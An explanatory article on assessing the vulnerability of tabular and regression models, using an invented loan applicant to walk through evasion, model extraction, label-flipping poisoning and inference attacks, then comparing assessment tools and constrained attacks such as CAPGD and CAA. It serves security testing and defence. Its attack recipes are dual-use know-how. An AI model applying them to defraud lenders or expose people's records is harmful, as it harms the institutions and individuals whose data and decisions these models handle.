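# Vulnerability assessment of tabular and regression models

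## Tabular models, their outputs and the attacks they face

A tabular model is a machine-learning model that takes one row of named columns, such as a loan application, a card payment or a patient's laboratory results, and returns a prediction. Banks, insurers, hospitals and network operators rely on such models. Vulnerability assessment means attacking a model and measuring how far the attacks succeed. Its vocabulary comes largely from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems compiled for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

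Little of this research concerns tabular data. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks and defences of all kinds between 2021 and July 2024. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for work that introduces or applies attacks on tabular models and found 53 studies. The two counts use different criteria (the review excludes papers mainly about defences), but the gap is too wide for this to matter much. Most methods were first developed for images, and many of the problems with tabular tests come from applying those methods to tables.

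### One loan application

Take an invented applicant who wants to borrow €15,000. Her application has seven numerical columns and one categorical column, and a model receives them in a changed form:

| Column | Her value | Average in the training data | Standard deviation | What the model receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 34 | 40 | 12 | −0.50 |
| Annual income | €40,000 | €36,000 | €16,000 | 0.25 |
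| Savings | €3,000 | €5,000 | €8,000 | −0.25 |
| Loan amount | €15,000 | €12,000 | €6,000 | 0.50 |
| Mortgage debt | €60,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 | 0.20 |
| Card debt | €4,000 | €3,000 | €4,000 | 0.25 |
| Total debt | €64,000 | €53,000 | €50,000 | 0.22 |
| Employment status | employed | – | – | 1, 0, 0 |

The last column of the table shows the values after scaling, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Without scaling, a change of 20 years in age would count the same as a change of €20 in income. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) computes the averages and standard deviations from the training rows alone and applies the limits on an attack to the scaled values.

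Employment status has no natural numeric value. One-hot encoding gives each possible status its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies, so "employed" becomes (1, 0, 0), "self-employed" (0, 1, 0) and "unemployed" (0, 0, 1). Coding them as 0, 1 and 2 in a single column would place "self-employed" halfway between "employed" and "unemployed".

One-hot columns can hold combinations of values that match no real record. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, an assessment tool that treats a row as invalid if a one-hot column holds anything other than 0 or 1, or if a feature has two active values or none. Legitimate data can contain a feature with no active value when the input omits that feature, but AURORA still rejects the row because an attack method cannot tell a missing field from a real zero.

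Other rules concern what the columns mean. Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish rules about which columns an attacker can change, which values a column may take (age is a whole number, say from 0 to 120) and how columns relate to each other. The applicant cannot change her date of birth, so a tester leaves age off the mutability mask, the list of columns open to change. Total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt. Suppose the lender also caps loans at 40% of annual income, which is €16,000 for her. An altered row that satisfies every such rule is a feasible example.

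The debt rule still holds after scaling, but it is easy to miss. Raising card debt by €400 moves the scaled card column by 0.1 and must move the scaled total by 0.008. A method built for pixels shifts each column separately and breaks the sum, so evasion tests on tables must enforce the rules during the attack.

### Three models read the row

Suppose the lender has three models. A label model returns "refuse". A probability model returns 0.22, the applicant's chance of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.20. A loss model returns €1,650, the lender's expected loss if it grants the loan. The label and probability models are classifiers because they sort applicants into discrete classes. The loss model is a regression model because its output is a continuous quantity.

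An outsider who sends altered applications to the label model learns only one bit from each answer. Suppose the model answers "refuse" at an income of €40,000 and "approve" at €56,000. The outsider can try the midpoint, keep the half that contains the switch, and repeat. Ten queries narrow the range containing the switch to about €16. But as long as every answer is "refuse", the outsider can't tell which column is worth changing.

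The probability model's output shows that immediately. If the model returns 0.214 for an income of €41,000, the slope is −0.006 per €1,000, and about €3,300 of extra income should bring her under the cutoff. That estimate assumes a constant slope, which many models don't have. Even so, one extra query per column is enough to rank the columns by how much changing them helps.

The loss model's output also reveals slopes, in euros, but the model has no boundary to cross, so it is unclear whether an attack that lowers the output from €1,650 to €1,610 has succeeded. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the usual formal definition, in which an altered row $x'$ is adversarial if $\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$ and $f(x') \neq y$, where $f$ is the model, $y$ the true label and $\varepsilon$ a small limit on the change. They state it for classifiers, and it fails if applied literally to regression. A predicted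 loss almost never equals the actual loss to the cent, so $f(x) \neq y$ already holds without an attack, and the "success rate" is close to 100% at $\varepsilon = 0$. A tester has to choose a threshold, such as €100 or 10%, and the result depends on that choice.

### Five attacks

Evasion happens at prediction time. The applicant overstates her income by €4,800 and borrows €3,200 from her brother for the week when the lender checks her savings. Neither step makes her more likely to repay, yet the probability model now returns 0.18 and the label model returns "approve". Asking for a smaller loan would not be evasion, because it lowers the real risk and the lower output is therefore correct. Dyrmishi and colleagues make a similar point about employment status, where switching from "employed" to "unemployed" changes only one column but a refusal afterwards would be correct.

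In an extraction attack, a competitor submits made-up applications and trains a surrogate, a copy of the model, on the answers. If the loss model is linear, the competitor can build the surrogate with arithmetic alone. One of the seven numerical columns follows from the debt rule, and one of the three one-hot columns follows from the other two. That leaves eight free quantities plus a constant, so nine well-chosen applications determine the model's output on every valid row. The surrogate would then have perfect fidelity, meaning that its outputs match the lender's. Its internal weights may still differ, because the weight on total debt can shift onto mortgage and card debt without changing any prediction. Nine answers from the label model would reveal much less, because each gives the competitor only one bit.

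Linear models are among the easiest to extract. According to Vassilev and colleagues, in the general case exact extraction is impossible, and even producing a copy that behaves identically is computationally infeasible. They add that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker can use a good copy to prepare stronger ones.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. If the lender retrains its model every quarter on closed loans and a broker supplies some of the records, the broker can mark defaulted loans from people with her profile as repaid, so that the next model approves her. Vassilev and colleagues call this label flipping. They also describe clean-label poisoning, where the attacker controls the rows but not the labels. For example, a fraud ring could take out small loans under her profile and repay them before applying for large ones. An attacker may want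 to change a few decisions, as in these examples, or make the model less accurate for everyone. In a regression model, the attacker does the latter by maximising the mean squared error.

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether her record was in the training data. Membership matters when it reveals something about her, for instance if the lender built the model only from customers in a debt-relief programme. A common method uses the tendency of models to fit their training rows more closely than other rows. Suppose she repaid an earlier loan, and the probability model gives that old record a default probability of 0.02 while similar repaid loans get about 0.15. The attacker guesses that the old record was in the training set. The label model would hide this difference by returning "approve" in both cases, although Vassilev and colleagues note that label-only versions of the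 attack exist.

In attribute inference, an attacker works out a missing value in someone's record. For example, an attacker knows everything on a woman's application except her employment status, and has seen a leaked memo giving her expected loss as €1,650. The attacker sends the loss model three versions of her row, each with a different employment status, and gets back €1,650, €1,900 and €2,700. The version listing her as employed returned €1,650, so the attacker concludes that she is employed. The label model would have returned "refuse" for all three versions, which would not have revealed her status. NIST's taxonomy describes attribute inference for people whose records were in the training data and discusses it alongside data reconstruction, but the attack in this example works on anyone whose output has leaked.

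### What the attacker has access to

White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the training settings. The lender's own testers have this access. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to test under such a strong assumption is to measure the model against the worst case. With black-box access, an attacker can only query the model and see its answers, which is roughly the position of an applicant using a web form. Grey-box access lies in between. For example, an attacker may know which columns the model reads and how the lender encodes them, but not the model's weights. The taxonomy singles out this kind of knowledge as important in finance.

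The attacker's access and the model's kind of output are separate matters, but they interact. Many label models compute a score internally and compare it with a cutoff. A white-box attacker can read that score, so label models and probability models are the same target. A black-box attacker sees only what the model returns, so research has split into score-based attacks, which use returned probabilities to estimate slopes, and decision-based attacks, which use only labels to search along the decision boundary. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) develops a decision-based attack for structured data. The taxonomy's account of query access mentions labels and confidences but not returned quantities such as euro amounts, which work just as well for estimating slopes.

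Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per evasion. An attacker could easily send that many to an open prediction service, but they would be rather conspicuous to a lender that logs every application. The attacker can avoid most of the queries by preparing the altered row on a surrogate model and submitting it once, in the hope that it fools the real model too.

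### Distances and budgets

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that a test allows, and it means nothing until the tester says how to measure change. Return to the evasion example. Income rises by €4,800, which is 0.3 in scaled units, and savings rise by €3,200, which is 0.4. The L-infinity distance takes the largest single change and the L2 distance takes the straight-line length:

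$$L_\infty = \max(0.3,\ 0.4) = 0.4 \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$$

A budget of 0.45 allows this row under L-infinity but not under L2. The gap between the two norms grows with the number of columns. An L-infinity budget of 0.4 lets every column move by 0.4 at once, which gives an L2 length of up to $0.4\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ columns, or about 0.57 for two columns and 1.26 for ten. Two tests with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ may therefore simulate very different attackers if they use different norms.

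A scaled budget also makes it hard to see what the attacker has to do. For this lender, 0.4 corresponds to €6,400 of income, €3,200 of savings or nearly five years of age. Whether an applicant could make such a change depends on payslips and bank statements, which the scaled budget does not take into account.

Distance budgets suit categorical columns worst. Switching from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) is a distance of 1 under L-infinity and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ under L2, whichever two categories are involved. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) identifies this large fixed distance as a basic problem, since changes to numerical columns can fool the same model within a much smaller budget. The problem is worse if nothing enforces the one-hot rule. A budget of 0.5 then rules out any real change of employment status but allows the impossible value (0.7,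 0.3, 0), which is at an L2 distance of only 0.42.

Silva and colleagues measure changes to numerical columns by straight-line distance on the scaled values, and changes to categorical columns by Hamming distance, the number of positions that differ. Switching one category for another changes two positions in the encoding, so it counts as a distance of 2. Dyrmishi and colleagues count changed columns before encoding, so the same switch counts as 1.

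### Why a vulnerability here is a rate

A security team can often tell whether ordinary software has a given flaw by checking its version number. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argue in *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that this seldom works for machine-learning models. Data shapes the model, so there is rarely one faulty line of code to find, and a team will probably have to attack the model to learn how vulnerable it is.

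The existence of a flip is also not much of a finding because any model that approves some applicants and refuses others has a boundary with people close to it on both sides, and some change will always flip the answer if the budget is large enough. It is more useful to report how often flips occur and under which conditions. For the lender, the result might be that 60 of 400 refused applicants were approved when the attacker could change income and savings within an L-infinity budget of 0.4, using returned probabilities and at most 1,000 queries per applicant. That is an attack success rate of 15%, give or take 3.5 percentage points for the choice of applicants. The rate may change if any of the conditions change.

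The measured rate is also only a lower bound, because this attack found 60 flips and a better one might find more among the other 340 applicants. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long history of defences that looked strong against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Some models can be proved to have no flip within a given budget, but the proofs take considerable computation. Vassilev and colleagues also object that published results routinely cannot be compared because they rest on different assumptions. Even the term "attack success rate" has no settled meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues count any wrong output as a success, while Silva and colleagues count only attacks that reach a class chosen in advance.

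Sources disagree about whether all these failures should be called "vulnerabilities". The definition quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) covers any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, including those caused by design decisions, so a loan model that applicants can game seems to qualify. NVIDIA, a vendor with a stake in the answer, holds that such failures do not meet the definition used by Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the standard catalogue of software flaws, and that the real vulnerabilities are usually in the software around the model. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) treats the question as open.

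As with detection, repair differs between software and models. A programmer can often remove a software flaw with a small local change, whereas a fix for a model tends to make failures only less frequent and to worsen the model in some other way. Lohn and Hoffman cite a competition to harden image classifiers in which the winning entry cut accuracy from 79% to 62%, and the same kinds of alteration still fooled the classifier more than half the time. They concede that this contrast has exceptions, since fixes for the hardware flaws Spectre and Meltdown were also slow to arrive and made computers slower.

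## How an assessment tool runs and which models it accepts

The lender's testers do not have to program these attacks themselves. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source Python library that began at IBM, includes all five kinds of attack. Counterfit, a command-line tool that Microsoft released in 2021, runs attacks from ART and other libraries. AURORA, which Silva and colleagues built, covers evasion of tabular classifiers. The other three tools are commercial. Dreadnode's platform attacks models over the web, Bosch sells the AIShield service, and Robust Intelligence, which Cisco bought in 2024, made a Python library that includes attacks on tabular models.

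The tools all run in much the same way. The tester connects the model, describes its columns and output, chooses attacks, sets limits on them, runs them, and receives metrics and a report. The first two steps determine which attacks can run.

### Connecting the model

A wrapper is a layer of code that gives every model the same interface, so one attack program works on models from different libraries. ART's *art.estimators.regression.scikitlearn* documents wrappers for regression models built with scikit-learn, a common Python library. The tester passes in the trained model and, optionally, the lowest and highest values a column may take. The wrapper returns predictions and squared errors. For a single decision tree, it also exposes the split thresholds, the leaf values and the number of training rows at each node, which a white-box attack can use.

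Dreadnode's *Traditional ML Red Teaming* tests a model from outside, through its prediction service. The tester supplies the service's address, a template for the request, and the position of the label or probabilities in the reply. AIShield's *Tabular Classification* accepts either an uploaded model file or the address of a hosted model.

Either way, the tester has to decide where the wrapper starts. The lender's rows go through one-hot encoding and scaling before they reach the model. *TabularBench*, a benchmark of attacks on tabular deep learning, notes that such feature engineering is often secret and out of the attacker's reach. If the wrapper covers only the model, the attack alters the encoded and scaled values instead of the data applicants submit.

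In one row of AIShield's *Vulnerability Analysis* (2024), a sample evasion report, the attack changed a bank customer's `housing` value from 1.0 to 0.973 and the `job` value from 0.818 to 0.846. The original job values in the report are all multiples of 1/11, so somebody probably numbered twelve jobs from 0 to 11 and scaled the numbers. If so, the attack turned job 9 into job 9.3. No customer can enter that on a form, and rounding it back to 9 might restore the model's original prediction.

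Moving the preprocessing inside the wrapper fixes this but changes the meaning of $\varepsilon$. If the testers give ART the averages and standard deviations, the wrapper scales each row itself and the attack works in euros and years. A budget of 0.4, which allowed a €6,400 change in income when applied to scaled values, now allows 40 cents. Raising the budget to 6,400 would restore the limit on income but let age change by 6,400 years, so each column needs its own limit. ART's basic preprocessing option only subtracts and divides, so it can scale values but not one-hot encode them. For the encoding, the testers need a custom preprocessor, which ART's *art.estimators* allows, or a scikit-learn pipeline that combines encoding, scaling and model in one object.

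In Robust Intelligence's *Adversarial Attacks*, the wrapper's predict function takes a raw row of named fields, preprocesses it and returns one probability. In a demonstration on a card-fraud model, the attack raised the score from 0.013 to 0.686 by changing a single field, `Count_1`, from 1 to 4,161. An analyst who knows the data can ask whether a count of 4,161 ever occurs.

The opposite mistake is to send raw rows to a wrapper that expects scaled ones. The loan model would then treat an income of €40,000 as 40,000 standard deviations above the average. Measuring accuracy on unaltered rows is a simple way to check for this mistake. In the AURORA case study, a network-intrusion classifier was 99.3% accurate on 1,000 clean rows, compared with 99.74% in its original evaluation, so it was evidently connected correctly.

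### Describing the columns

Dreadnode's platform receives a table row as a list of numbers, the same format it uses for image pixels. The target specification has no field for column names, column types or a mutability mask. An attack on the loan model could therefore change the applicant's age or break the debt rule, unless the lender's service rejects such rows.

AIShield accepts the names of categorical columns and a file with each column's minimum and maximum, but its documented inputs include no list of columns that must stay fixed. All four altered rows in the sample evasion report have a new value for `euribor3m`, the three-month interbank interest rate, which no bank customer can change. Declaring categorical columns may also do little to prevent unrealistic changes. The example request in AIShield's *Tabular Classification* interface page lists `job` and `housing` as categorical,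 and values in both columns became fractions in the sample report, but that report may come from a run with other settings.

How a tester describes the features to ART depends on the attack. For attribute inference, the tester can mark a group of one-hot columns as one feature. For membership inference, one method of generating synthetic training data treats every column separately by default and draws a value between 0 and 1 for each. ART's *art.attacks.inference.membership_inference* includes a warning that this is wrong for one-hot columns. If the tester keeps the default, the attack trains on employment statuses such as (0.31, 0.88, 0.05).

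Robust Intelligence lets the tester write a validity function, which takes a row and returns true or false. This is the most flexible of the six arrangements, since the function could enforce the debt rule and the loan cap, but it is easy to get wrong. The vendor's example is supposed to ensure that American Express cards are credit cards. As printed, it returns true only for American Express credit cards, so it rejects every other card, including the Visa debit card in the vendor's demonstration. An attack that used this function could not find a valid alteration of a Visa row without changing the card company, so the model would look more robust than it is.

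AURORA repairs rows after the attack has finished. It rounds whole-number columns and sets the highest value in each one-hot group to 1 and the others to 0. Because the repair comes last, some rows ended up back outside the attacker's chosen class. Silva and colleagues leave further rules about dependencies between columns to future work, so the debt rule would probably not hold after an AURORA run.

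### Describing the output

Dreadnode's specification requires the number of classes and the position of a probability vector or a label. AIShield's form for tabular models has a field for the number of classes, up to 200. A Counterfit target lists its output classes, and every classifier wrapper in ART (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) reports how many it has. The lender's label and probability models both have two classes, but the loss model has none, so no correct value can be entered for it.

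AURORA can work out the number of classes by querying the model across the dataset. If the testers connected the loss model, AURORA would presumably find almost one class per row, because applicants rarely have the same expected loss.

The testers could get around the problem by splitting losses into two classes at a cutoff of €1,600. The attacks would then run, but they would measure only whether a predicted loss crosses the cutoff. Lowering an applicant's predicted loss from €1,650 to €1,599 would count as a success, while lowering another's from €2,700 to €1,650 would count as a failure, although the second change is about twenty times as large.

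The connection also rules out some families of attack. Dreadnode documents evasion, extraction, membership inference and model inversion, which reconstructs a typical input for each class by searching for rows that the model assigns to that class with high confidence. It does not cover poisoning, because its attacks all go through a prediction address, and a poisoning test has to alter the training data and retrain the model. ART's wrappers, by contrast, include functions for training a model and for copying it so that the tester can retrain it from scratch.

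### Choosing attacks and setting limits

Each attack in ART has a list of requirements, and a function described in *art.attacks* tests whether a given wrapper meets them. For instance, a gradient attack needs a wrapper that supplies the slope of the model's error with respect to each input.

With Dreadnode, the tester manually chooses attacks that suit the model's output. HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack need only labels, while SimBA, which changes one column at a time, needs scores. Likewise, one extraction method trains the surrogate on labels and another on probability vectors. Dreadnode states that its attacks never need the target's training data, but the membership tests need records known to be in that data, preferably a few hundred, and an equal number that are not. An outside attacker usually doesn't have those records.

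An attack can pass every check and still add no evidence to an assessment. AURORA includes five attack methods, but only three produced evidence in Silva and colleagues' case study. They left out the Carlini & Wagner attack because it needs gradients, which the CatBoost model, an ensemble of decision trees, doesn't provide. Zeroth Order Optimization ran but didn't change the model's prediction for any row. Anyone reading a result from "five attacks" should therefore check whether any were left out or changed no predictions.

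Query limits vary widely. Dreadnode's examples allow 500 queries for one evasion and 2,000 for an extraction. AIShield's example request sets a limit of 10,000, and its *Limitations* lists a maximum of 400,000. Robust Intelligence's demonstration has no limit. Computing time also varies. In the AURORA case study, the Boundary Attack took 422 seconds on 1,000 rows, while A2PM, which Silva and colleagues treat as suited to tabular data, took 0.17 seconds.

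Attacks handle the perturbation budget in two ways. Some take a fixed $\varepsilon$ and either flip the row's label within it or fail. Others, including Dreadnode's Boundary Attack, find any row with a different label, then move it towards the original to make the change as small as possible. These attacks return a distance for each row, and the success rate is the share of distances within the budget. A tester can therefore calculate the rate for any budget without running the attack again.

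### Metrics and the report

For evasion attacks, Dreadnode reports whether the label flipped, how far the row moved, how many columns changed and how many queries the attack used. It also keeps the first 20 steps and every tenth step after that, so a tester can retrace the attack. Robust Intelligence prints the original row, the altered row and a list of changed fields. AIShield's *Vulnerability Report* describes a report that opens with an alert level and a recommendation on defences, then gives details of security and performance.

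Silva and colleagues count ART and Counterfit among tools that mostly generate attacks instead of comparing them, and they object that ART leaves the choice of metrics to the user. They are promoting their own tool, AURORA, but the criticism is fair, though limited. AURORA combines several rates into one score and charts the range of every column before and after the attack. In the case study, the charts showed values as high as 247,739 in one-hot columns after an attack without constraints, which a success rate alone would not have shown.

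### What each tool documents

| Tool | Threats | Inputs | Output kinds | Date of documentation | Still maintained? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ART | Evasion, extraction, poisoning, membership and attribute inference | Tables, images, audio, video | Labels, probabilities; numbers for some inference attacks | Undated; online in 2025 and 2026 | Yes, under continuous development in June 2026 |
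| Counterfit | Those of the libraries it calls | Tables, text, images | Classes | Released 2021 | Unclear |
| Dreadnode | Evasion, extraction, membership inference, model inversion | Rows of numbers, images, text | Labels, probabilities | Undated; online in July 2026 | Apparently |
| AIShield | Extraction for tables and forecasts; evasion for tables in a sample report | Tables, time series, images, text | Classes, forecasts | Undated; online in late 2026 | Apparently |
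| Robust Intelligence | Evasion | Tables | Probability from a binary classifier | Undated | Unclear |
| AURORA (Silva and colleagues) | Evasion | Tables | Labels, probabilities | 2026 | New, with public code |

AIShield's documentation is inconsistent about whether its tool tests tabular models for evasion. In late 2026 its input page for tabular classification still listed extraction as the only supported attack, and AIShield's *Time Series Forecasting* listed the same for forecasts. AIShield's *Image Classification* lists evasion and poisoning as well as extraction. Yet the company published an evasion report on a tabular classifier in August 2024, and its limitations page, online in May 2026, restricts tabular evasion analysis to data scaled between 0 and 1, which suggests that the tool does offer this analysis.

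AIShield's *Product Overview* makes the broadest claim, advertising theft, poisoning, evasion and inference tests for image, tabular and forecasting models. A comment in the tabular interface's sample code mentions evasion and poisoning, but it is probably boilerplate because the forecasting page has the same comment. AIShield most likely offers evasion tests for tabular models, and the input page is probably out of date. The evidence for poisoning and inference tests on tabular models is much weaker, so a buyer should ask for a sample report before relying on either.

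Unlike the other tools' documentation, AIShield's covers extraction of a model that returns numbers. The example request in AIShield's *Times Series Forecasting* has no field for classes. A sample forecasting report, AIShield's *Vulnerability Analysis* (2024), rates the surrogate by relative RMSE (root mean squared error, the typical size of a numerical error), whereas the 2024 report of the same title for a tabular classifier uses relative accuracy. But AIShield's *Analyze your models* doesn't list regression on tables among its tasks, so it's unclear whether this feature helps with the loss model.

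### Which ART attacks accept a regression model

ART is the only one of the six that documents wrappers for regression models, but having a wrapper doesn't mean that the attacks will take it. The documentation gives the accepted model types for each attack:

| ART attack | Accepts a regression model? | What the attack relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membership inference, learned | Yes, using errors only | Size of the error on each record |
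| Membership inference, rule-based | No | Whether the prediction is correct |
| Membership inference, label-only | No | Distance to the decision boundary |
| Attribute inference, black-box | Yes | The prediction and the other columns |
| Attribute inference through membership | Yes, if the membership attack does | Which value makes the record look most like a member |
| Attribute inference on a decision tree, Fredrikson method | Yes | The tree's structure and how common each value is |
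| Attribute inference on a decision tree, variant | No | Which value reproduces the known prediction |
| Extraction | No | A surrogate that is itself a classifier |
| Poisoning with access to the model | Documented for classifiers | Varies |
| Evasion | Depends on the attack | Often gradients or class labels |

Some of these refusals follow from how the attacks work. The rule-based membership attack counts a record as a training record only if the prediction is exactly right, so it would classify nearly all of the loss model's records as not training records. The label-only attack would have no decision boundary from which to measure a record's distance.

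Other restrictions seem to be implementation choices. ART's *attribute inference* has a decision-tree variant that tries each possible value of the missing feature and checks which one reproduces the known prediction, as the attacker with the leaked memo did with the loss model. The variant accepts only decision-tree classifiers, although the method should work better on regression trees than on trees that return only labels.

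The accepted attacks also have conditions. The learned membership attack can use a classifier's probabilities alone, but for a regression model it uses only the error, so an attacker would have to know the true value, which here is how much the lender actually lost on the loan. Attribute inference through membership needs a membership attack that accepts the same model and returns probabilities, and the learned attack is the only documented candidate. The black-box attribute attack has an option to rescale a regression model's output. The attack trains its own model on the prediction together with the other columns, and without rescaling, a value of 1,650 next to inputs between −1 and 1 could dominate the training.

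For extraction, ART's base class takes a general model as input but returns a classifier. One of ART's documented attacks always trains its surrogate on one-hot labels, which don't exist for a regression output such as a euro amount. For poisoning, the regression wrappers already have the retraining functions that a test needs, but the poisoning classes with access to the model are typed for classifiers.

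Whether an evasion attack in ART's *art.attacks.evasion* accepts a regression model depends on the attack and the model's wrapper. AutoAttack, a standard bundle of evasion attacks, requires a classifier. The scikit-learn regression wrappers list no gradient function, so they can't be used with attacks that require one. A neural network that predicts numbers may have a wrapper with gradients and pass the check for some white-box attacks. A tester can call the check to find out whether a given attack accepts a given wrapper.

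The lender could run membership and attribute inference on the loss model in ART, but its testers would have to write their own extraction and poisoning tests, and very likely their own evasion test. Technical difficulty doesn't fully explain these gaps. If the loss model is linear, an attacker could copy it with nine applications and some arithmetic, but the documentation for the six tools doesn't include that extraction test for regression models on tabular data.

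## Evasion tests on tabular classifiers

Most of the tools described so far would break the debt rule when attacking the loan application. Several research groups have built attacks that follow such rules, mainly against neural networks, and measured how much the rules change the result.

### The attack as an optimisation

An evasion attack searches for the altered row that makes the model most wrong. Until the predicted label flips, it doesn't show whether a change is helping, so attacks use the model's loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Suppose the applicant will default. The probability model gives that outcome a probability of 0.22, so the loss is 1.51. A change that lowers the probability to 0.21 raises the loss to 1.56, which helps the attack even though the lender would still refuse her.

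The whole problem is then

$$\max_{x'}\ \ell(f(x'), y)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon,\quad x' \models \Omega,\quad x'_j = x_j \text{ wherever } m_j = 0$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $\Omega$ is the set of rules, $\models$ means "satisfies", and $m$ is the mutability mask, with a 1 for each column that the attacker can change. Without the last two conditions, this is the standard attack on images.

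Rules that demand an exact equality cause the most trouble. In loan data from Lending Club, a US lender, the monthly instalment follows from the amount $P$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $n$:

$$\text{instalment} = \frac{P\,r\,(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n - 1}$$

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% monthly interest has an instalment of $332.14 a month. If the amount rises to $11,000, the instalment must rise to $365.36.

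As with the debt rule, an attack that changes each column separately almost always breaks the instalment formula. Suppose the standard deviations are $8,000 for the amount and $240 for the instalment, and the attack raises both columns by 0.1 in scaled units. The new row has an amount of $10,800 and an instalment of $356.14, but the formula gives $358.71 for that amount. A lender that recomputes instalments would reject the row because its instalment is $2.57 too low.

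### Gradient steps with penalties and repair

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduced CAPGD (Constrained Adaptive Projected Gradient Descent), an attack for neural networks. CAPGD builds on projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the row a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds the budget.

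CAPGD first turns every rule into a penalty, a number that is zero when the row satisfies the rule and grows as the row gets further from satisfying it. A rule $a = b$ becomes $|a-b|$, and $a \le b$ becomes $\max(0, a-b)$. The attack adds the penalties of two rules joined by "and", and takes the smaller penalty if they are joined by "or". One Lending Club rule requires that the term is 36 or 60 months and that open accounts do not exceed total accounts. A row with a term of 40 months, 12 open accounts and 10 total accounts has a penalty of $\min(4, 20) + \max(0, 2) = 6$.

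The attack then tries to maximise a score, which is the loss minus all penalties:

1. Start once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the slope of the score for each column and step uphill. The first step size is twice the budget.
3. Pull the row back inside the budget.
4. Mix this move with the previous one, in proportions of 75% and 25%, so that the row keeps some momentum.
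5. Repair the row. Where a rule has the form "this column equals that expression", overwrite the column with the value of the expression.
6. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the score, or if the best score has stalled at an unchanged step size.
7. After ten iterations, return the row with the best score.

A final check counts the row as a success only if it satisfies every rule, lies within the budget and gets the wrong class.

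The repair step matters because penalties bring an equality close to true without making it exact. In the instalment example, the repair would replace $356.14 with $358.71 and let the attack continue from a valid row. Removing this step raised the TabNet network's accuracy under attack on Lending Club from 6.3% to 30.4%. On the other three datasets, removing it changed results by at most 0.2 percentage points.

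CAPGD's predecessor, CPGD, also uses penalties, but it did not lower the accuracy of any of the five networks on Lending Club. CAPGD cut one network's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%. Step sizes may explain part of the difference. CPGD shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule, and with ten iterations the published formula makes each step a tenth of the previous one. If every gradient has length 1, the ten steps together cover about 11% of the budget.

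CAPGD failed completely on a network traffic dataset in which the model has to detect botnets, groups of hijacked computers. The dataset has 360 rules, two of which require one sum of packet counts to equal another. Each of these two rules involves 90 columns, and CAPGD's repair cannot help with them because neither side of the equation is a single column. Even when Simonetto and colleagues enforced only one of these equalities, CAPGD fooled none of the networks. When they enforced only the 34 limits on bytes per packet, CAPGD cut one network's accuracy from 95.1% to zero.

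### Evolutionary search and the combined attack

MOEVA (Multi-Objective Evolutionary Adversarial Attack) searches for adversarial rows without using gradients. It combines and mutates a population of candidate rows, then scores each candidate on three objectives: how wrong the model's output is, how far the candidate is from the original row, and how badly it breaks the rules for valid rows. The best candidates survive into the next generation. MOEVA can therefore attack tree ensembles, whose outputs change in jumps and have no useful gradient.

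The evolutionary attack requires a model that returns probabilities, and its standard setting of 100 generations with 100 offspring each uses about 10,000 queries per row. These requirements make it practical for a lender's own testers but not for an applicant.

CAA (Constrained Adaptive Attack) combines the two methods by running CAPGD on every row, then MOEVA only on the rows that CAPGD failed to flip. Simonetto and colleagues tested it on five neural networks and four datasets, with a straight-line distance budget of 0.5. They attacked only rows from the class that matters, such as phishing addresses or defaulted loans. The table gives robust accuracy for two of the networks, which is the share of those rows that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. The times are for MOEVA alone and for CAA.

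| Data | Network | Before attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing addresses | TabNet | 93.4% | 19.3% | 17.5% | 11.0% | 165 / 58 |
| Phishing addresses | STG | 93.3% | 72.6% | 58.2% | 58.0% | 90 / 73 |
| Lending Club | TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 68 / 23 |
| Lending Club | STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 60 / 57 |
| Botnet traffic | TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 157 / 182 |
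| Botnet traffic | STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 105 / 119 |
| Intensive-care survival | TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 77 / 25 |
| Intensive-care survival | STG | 77.6% | 65.1% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 64 / 59 |

Across 20 combinations of network and dataset, CAA was the strongest attack in 14, tied for strongest in five and came second in one. The paper's abstract reports 17 wins. CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA, except on the botnet data, where running CAPGD wasted time.

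Some of the apparent robustness on the botnet data disappeared when the search ran for longer. A third network, RLN, had an accuracy of 94.0% after 100 generations of MOEVA, 24.1% after 200 and practically zero after 1,000. Raising the perturbation budget tenfold instead made no difference. A report that gives $\varepsilon$ but not the number of generations would therefore omit the setting that decided the result. STG and a fourth network, TabTransformer, still had about 95% accuracy after 1,000 generations, which is better evidence of robustness, though not proof.

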